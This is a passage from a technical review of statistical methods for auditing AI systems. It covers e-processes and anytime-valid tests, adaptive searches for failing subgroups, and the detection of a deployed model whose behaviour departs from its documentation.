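*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) approximates the average time to a verdict as $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth of the logarithm of the evidence. At a true accuracy of 70%, that growth is 0.104 bits per question, so she needs about 42 questions. A conventional test planned in advance would need about the same number for an 80% chance of detection. At a true accuracy of 40%, she needs about nine. But at 80%, the evidence shrinks on average even though the claim is false, because the true accuracy is closer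 to the claim than to the 70% she bet on. The evidence grows on average only if the true accuracy is below about 78%.

### What exactly the evaluator has rejected

The 5% guarantee holds only if the claim the evaluator tests applies to the prompts she picks. Suppose a system always answers correctly on 17 of 20 topics and always fails on the other three, so its documented average of 85% is true. An evaluator who follows the failures soon finds a bad topic, and five wrong answers there raise her evidence to 32. She can correctly reject the claim that accuracy is at least 85% on every topic, but she would be wrong to conclude that the documented average is false. To test the average, she has to draw questions at random from the benchmark.

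The claim being tested should also account for the judge's errors. In the refusal example, the documented system refuses 95% of the time and the altered one 75%, so compliance multiplies the evidence by 5 and a refusal multiplies it by 0.79. If a judge misreads 5% of responses, the documented system produces "complied" verdicts 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The average multiplier then rises from 1 to 1.19, and an evaluator who ignores the judge's errors has a 20% to 35% chance of eventually rejecting true documentation. Calculating the multipliers from the rates of "refused" verdicts, 90.5% and 72.5%, restores the guarantee.

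Dependence between responses can also make the conclusion invalid. *Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) states that each update must be fair given the full history so far, not only on average. Suppose 15% of conversations reach a server that always answers wrongly and the rest reach one that never does. Overall accuracy is 85%, as claimed, but an evaluator who asks five questions in one conversation has a 15% chance of getting five wrong answers and falsely rejecting the claim. She can avoid this by treating the conversation as one observation or by starting a new conversation for each question.

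### The model's null and the auditor's null

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, design an audit whose conclusions remain valid when the auditor searches specifically for failures. The audit tests two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that the system scores at least $q$ on every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use (5% in their experiments), so rejecting it means that the auditor has found a failure. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will settle on failing subgroups within a budget of $m$ tests and keep choosing them afterwards. If this null is rejected, the system has passed this audit.

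The auditor needs many tests to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at rejecting the auditor's null before test $m$, because until then an auditor who will never find a failure can't be distinguished from one who is about to find one. The auditor therefore explores first and starts a second e-process at test $m$. If $q$ is 85% and she bets on 95%, she then needs 27 correct answers in a row to declare a pass. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so running both tests doesn't raise the error rate above 5%.

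A pass is evidence only against failures that the auditor's search could have found. An auditor who asks only about arithmetic will quickly reject the auditor's null for a system that is good at arithmetic but hopeless at chemistry. The two nulls become exact opposites only as $m$ grows without limit, and only if the auditor's search is certain to end up on failing subgroups whenever they exist. Choosing prompts purely by EIG from an incomplete list of hypotheses doesn't meet this second condition, since it would never select the everyday question that exposed the off-topic remarks. Random tests help only if the auditor uses their results to decide where to look next.

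Zhou and colleagues also try several ways of betting. The auditor can bet on a failure rate estimated from earlier answers instead of a fixed alternative such as 70%. This stays valid because the estimate never uses the answer being bet on. She can also spread her initial stake over many possible starting points, so that losses while she is still searching don't offset the evidence she finds later.

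The tests of these methods used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers, a threshold of 85% and at most 250 questions per audit. The adaptive auditor was a program that trained small neural networks on the answers so far to predict where the system would fail. It clearly outperformed auditors that fixed their sampling plans in advance. In runs with a planted weakness in chemistry, combining both ways of betting detected the weakness most often. An auditor told where the weakness lay could finish in 15 to 25 questions. The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty systems, a result that is formally correct but easy to misread.

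With no planted weakness, no method raised a false alarm in 100 runs. A true false-alarm rate of 2% would produce that result 13% of the time, so the proof is a better reason than the simulation to trust the 5% limit. The better auditors took longer to pass a sound system because they kept finding the questions that were hardest for it.

The second experiment used real data from a language model that had extracted 28 kinds of social information from 81 clinical notes. The model's overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. A developer could therefore have truthfully reported 88% for this system and still failed the audit. Over 40 runs, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the combined method again detected the failure more often than the other adaptive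 methods.

If the auditor writes her own prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a rejection shows that some failing group exists, but that group may make up less than 5% of use. Zhou and colleagues also left human auditors to future work.

### EIG for the choice, an e-process for the verdict

An evaluator can let EIG pick the prompts and an e-process decide the result. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, gives the general form. For each response, she divides the probability under a suspected alternative by the probability under the documented model $M_0$, and she multiplies these ratios together:

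$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, M_1)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, M_0)}$$

If $M_0$ is true, each ratio has an expected value of 1 whatever the prompt, so the tester can multiply ratios from different kinds of prompt and use any rule to choose the prompts. Choosing them by EIG affects how fast the evidence grows but not how often the tester falsely accuses the developer.

The documented system refuses item B, a harmful request, 99% of the time and the altered system refuses it 60% of the time, so compliance multiplies the evidence against $M_0$ by 40. A single compliance on the first query is therefore enough to reject $M_0$, and it has only a 1% chance of happening if $M_0$ is true.

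Now suppose her assumed model is poor and the system really refuses 90% of these requests. The documentation is still wrong, but each query reduces the evidence by 0.12 bits on average, and she will probably miss the departure unless a compliance comes early. If she had bet on 90%, she would have needed about 21 queries to detect it. Her poor model reduces the test's power but does not increase false alarms. Missing the departure also doesn't show that the documentation is right, although her posterior for $M_0$ would approach certainty.

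She can hedge by splitting her stake between several alternatives, since an average of e-processes is an e-process. Giving half to $M_1$ and half to a vague alternative at most doubles the ratio that $M_1$ must reach on its own, an increase of one bit. The vague half can also provide evidence from the everyday question, where $M_0$ and $M_1$ agree and the ratio between them is always 1. Choi also covers tolerances. If she puts the edge of the tolerance, such as the 92% refusal rate used earlier, in the denominator, every rate above it is also protected from false rejection.

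The expected discriminatory information (EDI) of a test is better suited to this purpose than its EIG, because it is the average amount by which the test increases the logarithm of the evidence when $M_1$ is true. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) treats this growth rate as the e-process counterpart of power. Responses that would clear the system don't help an e-process reject $M_0$. These include the refusals that provided most of the EIG of the request with rates of 70% and 1%. To reject the suspected alteration as well, she can track the reciprocal of $E_n$, which is an e-process against $M_1$.

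Even a clear rejection of the documented model doesn't identify the cause of the departure. Choi shows in simulations that the evidence for a proposed correction can cross the threshold because of a different kind of change. For example, a test designed to detect an altered system prompt may reject because of a routing fault.

### Choosing prompts to estimate a gap or a score

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) prefer to give an interval rather than a verdict. They measure the gap between how well a model ranks examples for one demographic group and for another, for instance when scoring comments for toxicity. Their program trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. It then queries the inputs on which the two models disagree most. This resembles choosing tests by EIG,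 and they suggest that future work treat auditing as a process of information gain over time.

The method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02 in a toxicity classifier built to be severely biased, with a gap of about 0.14. Random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini inferring occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. Loosening the tolerance to 0.05 on this second task reduced those numbers to 148 and 212, but the real gap was below 0.05, so a guess of zero would have met that tolerance without any queries.

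Here a poor assumed model can lead to a wrong conclusion as well as a poor choice of queries. The interval contained the true gap in at least 95% of checks for the toxicity classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models resembled less. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating such an interval as a guide without a guarantee. An auditor who needs a verdict could choose queries with their method and reach the verdict with a separate test.

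Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, consider agents that act over many steps. The auditor has logs from an older system and can afford a few trial runs in the environment. A run can't start wherever she likes, because the agent has to reach each situation through its own actions. She therefore designs a *probe policy*, a way of acting that leads to situations the new agent often meets and the logs rarely cover. It minimizes

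$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $d$ is how often the new agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and $q$ is how often the logs and trial runs together contain it. The sum grows without limit if the data leave out something the agent does. Weights of $d/q$, like those for the tricky prompts, then turn the combined record into an estimate of the agent's performance.

In a small grid world with 100 logged runs and five trials, the mean squared error was 0.085 with designed probes, 0.744 when the auditor ran the new agent, and 8.494 with random actions. The logs were chosen to miss most of the new agent's route, and with 200 trials, designed probes and running the agent gave almost equal errors. In a driving simulator built on real traffic logs, designed probes performed best in six of seven settings, all except the one with the fewest logs. The method needs the new agent's action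 probabilities, which an outsider querying a commercial API rarely has. It is also designed to estimate an average score, so it doesn't target rare behaviour that the documentation forbids.

### When the ranking of tests is itself noisy

An evaluator who estimates EIG by running a few variants of a model may pick a prompt whose score is high by luck. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) measured how reliable rankings based on such estimates are. A program had to identify which of six known configurations a small machine learning system had, such as mislabelled training data. It chose diagnostic experiments by how much the predicted results varied between configurations, a score closely related to Box and Hill's. With an average of 32 pilot runs per configuration and experiment, the chosen experiment was provably within 10% of the best score in 48% of decisions, even when the program concentrated its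 runs on the leading candidates.

The choices were still often good. Across four standard datasets, the program found the right configuration 91.0% of the time with four pilot runs and 95.8% with 16, compared with 96.2% when choosing by EIG with 16. With eight pilot runs, choosing experiments instead of running random ones raised the rate from 91.1% to 94.5% and took fewer experiments.

Ranking experiments by the wrong score was a bigger problem, even when the ranking was reliable. On one dataset where the noise differed between configurations, EIG led to the right answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the simpler score. Guo also simulated pilot runs that had drifted from the system under test. At the largest drift, all the error bounds on the scores held in only 7.5% of simulated cases, but the procedure still certified a best experiment in 170 of 200 cases and was wrong in five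 of those.

A provider's update can make an evaluator's pilot runs out of date in the same way. If she uses them only to choose prompts and set her bets, she may waste queries on prompts that no longer separate the hypotheses, but her e-process against $M_0$ keeps its 5% limit. If she also took the documented probabilities from those runs, she would lose that limit as well.
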